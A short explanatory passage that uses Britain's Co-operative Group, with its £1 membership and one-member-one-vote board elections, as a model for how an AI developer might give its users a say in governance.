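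Customers can have votes in a company without investing much money in it. Britain's Co-operative Group, which runs food shops and funeral homes, lets people join for £1. Each member has one vote, however much they spend, and members elect some of the directors and can stand for those seats if they have suitable experience. An AI developer could offer its users similar rights without selling them shares, and its investors could keep their right to the profits. It would have to stop people from registering thousands of false accounts and persuade its founders or trustees to give up some of the board seats they now fill.
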